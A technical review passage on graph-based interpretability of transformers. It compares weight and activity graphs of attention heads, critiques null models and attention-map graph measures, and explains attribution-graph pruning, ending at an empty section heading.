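Researchers cannot tell from a correlation graph alone whether its hubs pass information to other nodes, or from a weight graph alone whether the model uses its connections. They can at least check whether the two graphs agree if they build both on the same nodes. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li et al.) does this with the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare maps of nerve fibres with correlations in brain activity.

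### The weight edge

An earlier head A can influence a later head B by changing B's queries, keys or values. Head A multiplies what it reads by $W_O^A W_V^A$ and adds the result to the residual stream, and head B multiplies the stream by its own matrices. Li and colleagues measure each route by the size of the combined product:

$$
\begin{aligned}
w_Q &= \lVert (W_K^B)^\top W_Q^B \; W_O^A W_V^A \rVert \\
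w_K &= \lVert (W_Q^B)^\top W_K^B \; W_O^A W_V^A \rVert \\
w_V &= \lVert W_O^B W_V^B \; W_O^A W_V^A \rVert
\end{aligned}
$$

Size is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the weight of the edge from A to B is $w_Q + w_K + w_V$.

Each of the three is a product $RW$ of a matrix that reads and a matrix that writes. The post *formalizing composition* expands its size in terms of the directions that the two matrices use. If A writes along its direction $l$ with strength $s_l$, B reads along its direction $k$ with strength $\sigma_k$, and the angle between the two directions is $\theta_{kl}$, then

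$$\lVert RW \rVert^2 = \sum_{k,l} \sigma_k^2\, s_l^2 \cos^2\theta_{kl} .$$

Rotating the residual stream turns A's directions and B's directions together. The strengths and angles stay the same, and so does the edge.

Multiplying two 768-by-768 matrices for every pair of heads would be slow, but each head passes everything through 64 dimensions. With $M = W_Q^B W_O^A$, the query edge can be written as

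$$w_Q^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(M^\top \left[W_K^B (W_K^B)^\top\right] M \left[W_V^A (W_V^A)^\top\right]\right),$$

in which every factor is only 64 by 64. On Llama-3.1-8B this cuts the memory needed about 1,000-fold.

The original composition score in the Transformer Circuits Thread divides by the norms of both matrices and subtracts the average score of random matrices, but Li and colleagues do neither. If the directions of A and B were unrelated, the edge between them would still have a weight of about $\lVert R\rVert \lVert W\rVert/\sqrt{768}$, a product of two scales like the one that produced a false core in random weights. Doubling A's output matrix doubles the weight of every edge leaving A.

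Size can matter, since a head that writes longer vectors can have more influence, but the sum of the three routes depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling everything that each part of the model writes to the stream leaves the predictions unchanged, because the normalisation before each layer cancels the change. But it doubles the query and key terms and quadruples the value term, which contains two output matrices. Suppose one edge has query, key and value terms of 4, 4 and 1, and another has terms of 1, 1 and 5. The first edge is stronger before the doubling, with 9 against 7, but the second is stronger afterwards, with 24 against 20.

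A single score per pair of heads can also miss a real link. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that heads known to interact in GPT-2 Small did not reliably have higher composition scores than random heads, even after division by size. The score adds up 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions, and some of the links they studied used only one or two. When they scored a head's 64 directions separately, one direction of head 6 in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its link to head 9 in layer 9.

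### The activity edge

For the other graph, Li and colleagues record the length of the vector each head writes at each token, $x_i(t) = \lVert o_i(t) \rVert$. The edge between two heads is the Pearson correlation of their lengths over about 100,000 tokens of varied text (50,000 for Llama). Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, and multiplying all of a head's lengths by the same positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so a head doesn't get stronger edges just by having large matrices.

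Length doesn't measure content, however, so two heads correlate if they write long vectors at the same tokens, even if the vectors have nothing in common. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, when no token is relevant to a head, the head sometimes attends to a default token with a small value vector. Two unrelated heads that do this at the same positions would correlate for that reason alone.

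Heads in one layer also read the same residual stream, which Li and colleagues consider the main source of misleading correlations. For their preferred version of the graph, they therefore remove the effect of the residual stream vector's length at each token from every head's record before correlating the heads. If two heads have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the vector's length, the correction reduces the correlation between them to 0.22.

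This correction probably removes little of what the heads share. The normalisation step removes the stream's length before any head reads it, so the heads in a layer share the direction of a vector with 768 dimensions or more. The paper also seems, from its notation, to use the stream's length before the first layer, which may differ from its length in later layers. After the correction, links within layers are still strong in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and Li and colleagues themselves attribute them to common input.

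A fuller correction would use partial correlations, which control for all the other heads at once. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so 100,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.003. *Partial correlation as a tool for mapping functional-structural correspondence* reports that partial correlations in brain scans match fibre maps better than ordinary correlations do, although the match depends on reducing noise and applying a threshold. Controlling for the other heads still would not remove the effect of input that heads share from tokens or MLPs.

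### Four null models

Li and colleagues use four null models, each with 10,000 random versions.

| Null model | What it randomises | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-shuffled activity | The timing of each head's activity relative to the others | How fast each head's activity fluctuates |
| Rewired activity graph | Which heads share an edge | Each head's degree |
| Permuted heads | The order of the heads within a layer | Every head's matrices and its layer |
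| Permuted labels | Which role each head of a known circuit has | The communities and the number of heads per role |

Phase shuffling and rewiring are both too easy to pass as tests, as they are for brain correlation graphs.

Permuting the heads does not help find hubs. Moving whole heads to new positions within their layer and recalculating the edges only relabels the graph, so every strength, clustering coefficient and knotty-centrality score stays the same. This null model can only test whether the weight graph corresponds to something outside it, such as known groups of heads or the activity graph.

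### Tests with known answers

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, and each group of four heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix. Li and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that these groups would appear in both graphs.

In the weight graph, heads in the same group have almost identical incoming edges. The cosine similarity between their lists of edges is 0.997 for keys and 0.995 for values, which Li and colleagues say follows from the shared matrices. They treat the query result (0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them) as less trivial, but the formula for $w_Q$ also contains the shared key matrix. Similarity between groups is also high, at about 0.94 even for values, so any two heads in a layer seem to receive their strongest edges from mostly the same earlier heads. Edges that reflected only the sizes of the matrices would produce a similar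 pattern, with a similarity of exactly 1.

In the activity graph, the average absolute correlation is 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer. Li and colleagues stress that this difference was not guaranteed, because each head has its own query and output matrices. But heads that share a value matrix use the same value vectors, so if they attend to similar tokens, their outputs will grow and shrink together. Li and colleagues report no untrained control for Llama, and an untrained Llama might well show the same pattern, since heads with random weights tend to spread their attention fairly evenly.

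They also divided the activity graph into communities and measured purity, the share of a group's heads that fall in the group's most common community. Purity was 0.795, compared with 0.685 when they shuffled heads within layers. That means about 3.2 of a group's four heads were in the same community, compared with 2.7 by chance. The difference is far too large to be luck. It confirms that the method can detect a feature of the architecture, but it is not evidence of organisation that the model learned.

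The test on GPT-2 Small is more directly about learning. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified 26 heads in seven roles that help the model finish sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Li and colleagues checked whether heads with the same role fall into the same community of the activity graph, and ran the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. The table gives the normalised mutual information, which measures how well the communities match the roles, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

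| Communities | Mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.37–0.41 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Random-weight copy | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, roles shuffled | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Three equal bands of layers | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The shuffled roles are a fairer baseline than the random copy because they keep the sizes of the trained model's communities. Purity is also a lenient measure, since it would be 1 if all the heads were in a single community.

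The last row is calculated from the published positions of the 26 heads. It uses no activity and only divides the heads into layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, but it matches the roles better than the communities do. Heads with the same role tend to be in nearby layers. For example, all 13 heads that copy names, suppress them or act as backups are in the last three layers. Communities that partly follow the order of the layers would therefore match the roles even if the activity graph contained nothing specific to the circuit, and shuffling roles across layers cannot rule this out.

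The activity graph has a modularity of 0.176 in the trained model and 0.008 in the random copy, so training produces groups of heads that are active together. The strongest weight edge is about 100,000 times as strong in the trained model as in the copy. Better alignment between heads could explain at most a factor of 28 (the square root of 768), because perfect alignment exceeds the average for random directions by that factor. The remaining factor of more than 3,000 must come from larger weights in the matrices.

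Li and colleagues mention "hub heads" that appear in the trained weight graph but not in the random copy. This difference would also appear if training had only enlarged some heads more than others. A better control would keep each trained head's size and randomly rotate what it writes, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* does for each pair.

### How far the two graphs agree

Li and colleagues measure agreement as the correlation between weight edges and activity edges across all pairs of heads in different layers. They also calculate this correlation separately for the early, middle and late thirds of each model. A dash marks a value they do not report.

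| Model | All layers | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.011 |

*Beyond tractography in brain connectivity mapping with dMRI morphometry and functional networks* gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the corresponding figures in brains. Only the early layers of Pythia-160M reach that range. GPT-2 Small has the same number of layers and heads, but its weight and activity graphs agree most in the late layers, so the number of layers and heads does not determine where the graphs agree.

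The two graphs can be related at some scales even when their overall agreement is near zero. In GPT-2 Small, only 2,592 of the 9,504 head pairs have both heads in the same third of the layers. The other 73% connect different thirds, and distance may affect the two graphs in opposite ways. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) found that composition scores in GPT-2 Small are often high between widely separated layers. Activity correlations may be higher between neighbouring layers, which read nearly the same residual stream.

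Suppose three pairs of nearby heads have weight edges of 1, 2 and 3 and activity correlations of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. Three distant pairs have weight edges of 3, 4 and 5 and activity correlations of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The two graphs agree perfectly within each group, but the correlation between them over all six pairs is zero. Pooling can also produce a positive correlation when there is none within the groups, so differences between layers could create some of the positive values in the table. Permuting heads within layers would separate these effects, because it keeps the layer averages and breaks only the match between individual heads. Li and colleagues have this null model but don't report the range of agreement it produces.

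There is also reason to expect poor agreement even between heads that do communicate, because the activity graph compares two heads at the same token, whereas keys and values carry information from one token to another. Only queries work within a single position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* finds that head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small is the strongest source of key input to every induction head, a type of head that continues repeated text. Head 11 attends to the previous token, and its output gives an induction head information about which word came before each position. An induction head at token 500 may be using output that the earlier head produced at token 200, so a correlation between the lengths of the two heads' outputs at token 500 could miss the link completely.

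Neurons fit this explanation. They read and write at the same position, and in GPT-2 Small the output direction of some neurons is close to the input direction of later ones. The same paper finds a median absolute correlation of 0.31 between the activities of these pairs, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. So weights and activity can agree quite well in a transformer when both describe the same kind of link.

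### A core in only one graph

If a core appeared in the weight graph alone, its members could exchange information with many heads, but the model might rarely use those connections. The heads might also just have large matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues removed the influence of size with the projection kernel, which measures only how much two heads' subspaces overlap. Across all pairs in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between this measure and the composition score was between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on the route. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, it was between −0.25 and 0.19, so the two measures disagree about the strongest edges, on which hubs depend.

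Head 7 in layer 4 is a hub in the graph built with the projection kernel. It attends almost entirely to its own position, so it mostly reads from and writes to the residual stream at the same position. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that it relays information to later layers, but acknowledge that the residual stream could carry that information without it. A head like this could score highly as part of a core without being needed for communication.

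A core that appeared only in the activity graph could consist of heads that respond to the same input but never influence one another. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that focused their attention on the same examples, then disabled the groups. One group in OLMo 1B (about a billion parameters) consists of five heads in the first layer. Disabling them raised the loss on a text-repetition task by 1.85, while disabling five random heads from that layer raised it by 0.60 on average. But the model was right only 1% of the time before any heads were disabled, and the effect varied widely across the random sets. More importantly, all five heads are in one layer, so they would have no edges between them in a weight graph and could not be a connective core, however much the model depended on them.

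A group found from activity can stand out clearly from chance without helping the model. Xu found such a group in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and disabling it improved the model's predictions. Disabling a group found from weights can harm the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* divides a normalised weight graph of GPT-2 Small into communities, one of which has 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to benefit from repeated text, compared with 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. This is strong evidence that the community does a particular job. The experiment did not test whether it also connects communities with different jobs, as a core would have to.

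Finding the same core in both graphs would be better evidence, because the correlations are not affected by the size of a head's matrices. Li and colleagues did not look for a shared core. Their overall agreement figures do not show whether one exists, since two graphs could share some hubs even if their individual edges hardly matched. Testing for one would require directly comparing the strengths of heads in the same layer across the two graphs. In Llama, heads that share key and value matrices would tend to become hubs together. Yamagiwa and colleagues found many ties between such heads in a Qwen model and left that model out of their hub analysis.

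Both of Li and colleagues' graphs also omit the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If head A influences head B only through neurons in between, the weight graph may contain no strong edge for that route, and the activity graph may show a correlation between the heads but not the neurons that cause it. The omitted neurons could also belong to a core. The weight graph can include them, since *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores heads and neurons with one formula. It shows that heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 Small mostly broadcast to many later heads, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive. A connective core has to do both, so the first heads to test would be those that receive and broadcast more than others in their layer.

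## Attention maps as graphs of tokens

Each attention head also produces a graph whenever the model reads a text. The nodes are the token positions, and the edge from position $i$ to position $j$ has weight $A_{ij}$, the share of $i$'s attention that goes to $j$. Information moves the other way, from $j$ to $i$. There is a separate graph for every head, layer and text, so GPT-2 Small produces 144 graphs for a single sentence.

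### A hub without learning

Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so its outgoing strength is always 1 and cannot identify a hub. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) points out that every head also has the same total attention. Its method weights heads by their total attention when combining them, which for ordinary attention is a plain average.

Incoming strength does vary, but the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, determines much of the variation. Suppose a head has learned nothing, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. In a text of $n$ tokens, token $j$ then receives

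$$s_j = \sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i}.$$

If each token in a 100-token sequence spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token receives a total attention of 5.19, the tenth 2.36, the fiftieth 0.71 and the last 0.01. The mean is 1, so the first token looks like a hub.

Trained models often put far more attention than this on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can serve as the default target for heads when nothing in the text is useful to them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces sinks to the way attention averages value vectors, and reproduces sinks at other positions.

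Because of the causal mask, early tokens divide their attention among few others, so their weights are large. A cut-off that keeps only the largest weights therefore produces a densely connected core of early tokens. If a researcher leaves out self-attention and keeps the strongest 10% of the 4,950 remaining weights, all but one pair of the first 32 tokens share an edge, and the other 68 tokens have no edges.

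### Combining heads and layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two ways to combine the maps of a whole model. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer to get a single map $W^{(\ell)}$. They then add the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own content:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I .$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. Each entry in the result adds up the weights of all routes from an input token to a token in the last layer, where a route's weight is the product of its edge weights. Attention flow treats the edge weights as capacities and calculates the maximum flow between the two tokens.

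Suppose two separate routes connect a pair of tokens, one with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 and the other with weights of 0.4 and 0.5. Rollout gives $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. Flow gives $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$, because each route's capacity is its smallest edge weight.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the input tokens one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention from the position where the model makes its prediction.

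| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the higher layers, both methods are much better than raw attention. But on a model that classifies film reviews, none of the three had a correlation above 0.14 with another measure of importance. Doubling the length of the text also multiplies the computation needed for flow by 16, and *AtMan* (2023) describes flow as too computationally intense for large language models.

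The model in this test had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a model with a causal mask, both methods will favour the first tokens unless researchers correct for how many tokens each position can attend to. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this bias grows with depth. If attention is uniform in every layer, rollout traces 0.5% of the last of 100 tokens back to the first token after one layer, and 57% after twelve.

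Even without a mask, multiplying attention maps across many layers can make all tokens appear to draw on nearly the same sources. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied transformers that predict a person's age from 72 medical measurements, with one token for each. Each row of the rollout matrix describes the sources one token draws on. They compared the rows using a measure that is 1 if two tokens draw on entirely different sources and 0 if all tokens draw on the same ones in the same proportions. It fell from 0.17 in models with three layers to 0.0000015 in models with 20.

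Uniform attention would produce almost the same fall, halving the measure with every layer to 0.125 after three layers and about 0.000001 after 20. So the convergence is weak evidence of what the models learned. Training did affect which sources the tokens converged on, since some measurements stood out in the trained models while the untrained profiles were almost uniform. But a source that seems to broadcast to every token in a deep rollout may do so because of the multiplication.

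### Attention is not influence

A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little. Token $j$ adds $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ to a head's output at position $i$, where $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$, so its contribution depends on the length of $f(x_j)$ as well as on the attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT gives high attention weights to the token that separates two passages, but $f(x_j)$ for this token tends to be shortest where the weights are highest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token generally contributes little. Common words also had shorter $f(x_j)$ vectors than rare ones.

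An attention sink can receive most of a token's attention and still add little to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open-weight models, the sink's value vector is typically one third to one tenth as long as the head's other value vectors. Suppose the first token is a sink that receives 80% of a token's attention, and its value vector has length 0.1. It then contributes a vector of length 0.08, while another token that receives the remaining 20% and has a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2.

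Contribution lengths make better edges than attention weights. They stay the same when the residual stream is rotated, and they allow outgoing strength to vary. But two long contributions can cancel, and later layers may not use what a head writes. Estimating a contribution's effect on the output requires tracing it through the rest of the model, as attribution graphs do with internal features.

### Percentiles, loops and eigenvalues

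The softmax gives some attention to every position the mask allows, so researchers have to either drop the weak edges or use measures that work without a cut-off. Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, drop the weak edges to detect false statements in generated text. They average the heads in each layer, keep the strongest 10% of the weights, and track how loops (closed chains of edges) form and disappear from one layer to the next. A classifier then detects patterns in how long the loops last.

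On a set of annotated passages processed by Llama-2-7B, the best version of the method averaged 0.79 over five runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main results report its best run, which scored 0.82. An earlier score based on attention reached 0.72. Keeping 5%, 20% or 30% of the weights instead changed the best version's score by only about 0.02.

However, for a text of a given length, fixing the share of edges largely fixes the number of loops. A graph with $T$ tokens, $m$ edges and $c$ separate pieces has $m - T + c$ independent loops. If 10% of the possible edges are kept, a text of 100 tokens has 495 edges and at least 396 loops in each layer, while a text of 200 tokens has 1,990 edges and at least 1,791 loops. The number of loops therefore grows with the length of the text, and longer passages can contain more errors. A classifier that used only length would show how much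 of the result length explains.

Persistent homology avoids choosing a cut-off by adding edges in order of strength and recording when separate groups of tokens join and when loops appear. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (Snopov and Golubinsky, 2024) uses it to find security flaws in computer code. The paper's best classifier was right 65% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model trained for the task. The mask still affects the result, because if attention were uniform, tokens would join the graph in the order they appear in the text.

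Noël also avoids a cut-off by using the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph. One of them, the Fiedler value, is high when the graph is hard to split in two. Using this value and several measures that combine the graph with the tokens' vectors, Noël distinguished valid from invalid mathematical proofs with 83% to 86% accuracy in seven models. Deleting steps from human-written proofs or inserting wrong ones also shifted the measures, so they do not just reflect who wrote the proof. But the study relabelled between 33 and 51 rejected proofs as valid, depending on the model. A proof's validity should not depend on the model, so the labels may not be fully independent of the measures.

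The mask also limits the Fiedler value. Noël makes the graph undirected by averaging $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$. No other token can attend to the last one, so the last token's strength is at most 0.5. This caps the Fiedler value at about 0.5, however well connected the other tokens are. Uniform attention gives exactly 0.5 at any length, so a head that has learned nothing can score about as high as any trained head.

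### The comparison with brain networks

*A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 62,480 attention heads from 151 language, vision and multimodal models with seven human brain networks. The brain data are correlations in the resting activity of 1,042 people. To get one graph per head instead of one per text, the researchers replaced the text with the vectors that models use to mark positions. They then calculated five numbers for each graph (clustering, modularity, path length, efficiency and variation in node strength) and measured how similar these were to the same numbers for each brain network.

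Language models were generally among the most brain-like. Depending on the category of language model, 53% to 89% of heads fell into the most brain-like of four clusters. Among 30 vision models, similarity to the brain did not correlate significantly with image recognition accuracy ($r = 0.27$, $p = 0.16$).

The path lengths probably contain little information about routes. Chen and colleagues rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and define the distance between two tokens as $1 - w$. A detour through a third token is then shorter than a direct edge of weight $w$ only if the detour's two weights sum to more than $1 + w$. If most weights are small, this rarely happens, so the mean path length is close to 1 minus the mean weight.

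The main significance tests randomise the brain networks and leave the attention graphs as they are. As an additional control, Chen and colleagues compare each measure with its values in random graphs that match the head's graph in size, density and weights:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}} .$$

This removes the influence of a few large weights, but the null model can put those weights anywhere. A head that mostly attends to nearby positions will therefore have more clustering than its random copies, much as links between neighbouring layers can make a graph of heads look like a small world. The published formula for the attention graphs also omits the causal mask, so GPT-2's graphs include attention to later tokens, which the mask prevents when the model runs.

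Many newer models mark positions by rotating queries and keys, so they have no position vectors to use. For the language models among these, Chen and colleagues used GPT-2's vectors instead, and found that shuffled or random vectors gave very similar results. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from the learned weights. However, the method itself could also produce patterns that do not depend on the vectors. Running it on models with random weights would separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues also caution that two networks can have identical scores but perform completely different computations.

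### Six degrees of separation between words

*Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, August 2026) reported small-world networks of tokens in two language models. Two tokens share an edge if the cosine similarity of their vectors in a given layer exceeds a cut-off, so the edges are not attention weights. Sayeedi used 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each 150 to 300 tokens long, which is short for a study of long contexts. In each passage, a separate model picked two words with very different meanings at least 20 tokens apart, and Sayeedi counted the steps between them in the network.

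In layer 2, a path almost never connected the two words. The table shows results for a late layer of each model. The number of steps is an average over only the passages that had a path.

| Cut-off | Qwen2.5-1.5B, passages with a path | Steps | Phi-3-Mini, passages with a path | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | – | 12.3% | 4.93 |
| 0.81 | 7.5% | 4.93 | 42.0% | 3.60 |
| 0.75 | 48.5% | 4.34 | 64.2% | 2.16 |

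For the same layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a cut-off of 0.81, this table lists 7.5% and 4.93 steps, but another table in the paper lists 92.4% and 3.42 steps. The second pair of figures also appears in a test on a different dataset, so at least one set of results may contain a copying error.

Even if the numbers are right, they do not establish a small world, because short paths are normal in random graphs. In a random graph with 200 nodes and an average of four edges per node, two nodes are typically about $\ln 200 / \ln 4 = 3.8$ steps apart. Sayeedi reports neither clustering nor a null model. Clustering would need a careful null model because strong cosine similarities form triangles, as correlations do. The difference between early and late layers could also arise if the vectors in late layers share a common direction, which would make all tokens more similar. Subtracting the average vector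 before calculating similarities would test this.

### A null model that respects the mask

A fair null model for an attention graph has to preserve the causal mask and the row sums. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) uses degree-preserving rewiring to test gene networks. In a causal language model, this rewiring can create edges to later tokens, which the mask blocks.

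*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) offers a better starting point. It randomly shuffles each token's attention weights among the positions that the token can attend to, so each row still adds up to one and is as focused as before. The study used this to measure how much repeatedly applying an attention map can temporarily amplify a signal. The raw measure reflected only the mask. Most heads scored lower than their shuffled copies, and a minority scored higher.

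The same null model can test for hubs, and its average is easy to calculate. After shuffling, each position that token $i$ can see receives $1/i$ of its attention on average, however focused the head is. The expected incoming strengths are therefore the same as under uniform attention. If $q_i$ is the sum of the squared weights in row $i$, the score for token $j$ is

$$z_j = \frac{s_j - \sum_{i \ge j} 1/i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \ge j} \left(q_i/i - 1/i^2\right)}} .$$

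The standard deviation for the first token is largest, at 1.9, when every token puts all its attention on one position. A first token that receives 60 units of attention is therefore at least 29 standard deviations above its expected value, so this test would confirm that it is a sink.

Finding other hubs requires a stricter null model, because sinks and attention to nearby tokens are common. One could leave the first token's weights in place and shuffle the rest only among positions at similar distances, such as 4 to 7 tokens back or 8 to 15. If the analysis averages several heads, they should all get the same shuffle, since independent shuffles would partly cancel out and make the null model's spread too small. The shuffled maps should then go through the same cut-offs and calculations as the real ones. A token that still stands out receives more attention than its position can explain.

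### Why a hub token is not a connective core

An attention graph that passes such a test can help describe how information moves among the tokens of a text, especially if its edges take the value vectors into account. It might show that many later tokens get information from a name in the first sentence. But the nodes are tokens in the text, not parts of the model. The same heads and neurons work at every position, while another text has different tokens and possibly different hubs. A connective core would have to be a set of components that links other components on many texts.

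The first token could not act as a core even within one text, because it can attend only to itself and so has no information about the rest of the text to pass on. It still meets the definition of a centre node in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), which is a node from which every other node is reachable, because all later tokens can attend to it. A token in the middle, such as a full stop, could collect information from earlier words and make it available to later ones. To connect this with a core, a researcher would have to find out which heads and neurons write to and read from that position, and whether the same ones do so in other texts.

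## Attribution graphs and what pruning does to them

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one token. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the possible output tokens and the internal features between them, and its edges estimate how much each node contributed to later ones. Unlike a path through a correlation graph, a path through an attribution graph represents a route by which information may have reached the output. This makes attribution graphs attractive to researchers looking for a connective core, but they usually prune most of the nodes and edges before examining a graph.

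### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version of the method at Anthropic that many later studies have adopted. They avoid using MLP neurons as nodes because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a much larger set of features. Only about a hundred features are active at a typical token. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

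$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the activities of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets an activity to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When features replaced the research model's MLPs entirely, its top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply the part of the MLP outputs that the features miss. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values they had on that prompt. The resulting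 model matches the original's activity and output exactly, although it may respond differently if someone changes a feature.

With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t} ,$$

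where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $J$ carries what it writes through the residual connections and the fixed attention heads to the target's layer and position. A source with an activity of 3 and an effect of 0.5 per unit has an edge of 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its activity before the threshold, so if the only other edges are 2 and −0.5, the total is 3.

This construction avoids two problems of weight graphs. The edges leaving a feature stay the same if the residual stream is rotated, or if the feature's activity is doubled and what it writes per unit is halved. However, attention heads are no longer nodes. Their effects are part of the edges, so a core made of heads could not appear as a set of nodes.

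### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output along every possible route. They take the absolute values of the edges and divide the edges into each node by their sum:

$$\hat A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I .$$

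The first term of $B$ contains the direct edges, the second contains the two-step routes, and so on. A route's strength is the product of the shares along it. A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of $B$, or, if the graph has several possible outputs, the probability-weighted average of its entries in their rows. Because of the absolute values, two inputs that cancel each other out both count as influence.

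To prune an attribution graph, researchers first keep the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges, enough to account for about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

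Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable. The table shows how changing the node threshold affects the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
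|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Other studies use different limits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential features and keeps 95% of edge influence, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) starts from 7,500. Even with the same thresholds, the size of a pruned graph depends on how evenly influence is spread. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator with the 80% and 98% thresholds. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the image part of the model and 493 for features in the text part, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Density and path length depend on the number of nodes, so pruning alone can make two graphs differ on these measures.

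There is good evidence that the influence scores reflect real effects. Ameisen and colleagues disabled every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the activity of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores. They note that direct edges are almost certain to pass such a test when attention stays fixed, so the evidence is mainly about indirect effects. The method is also less reliable over long routes, which a core linking distant parts of a model would depend on. When they made the same change in the original model and the replacement, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

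### How pruning moves the hub

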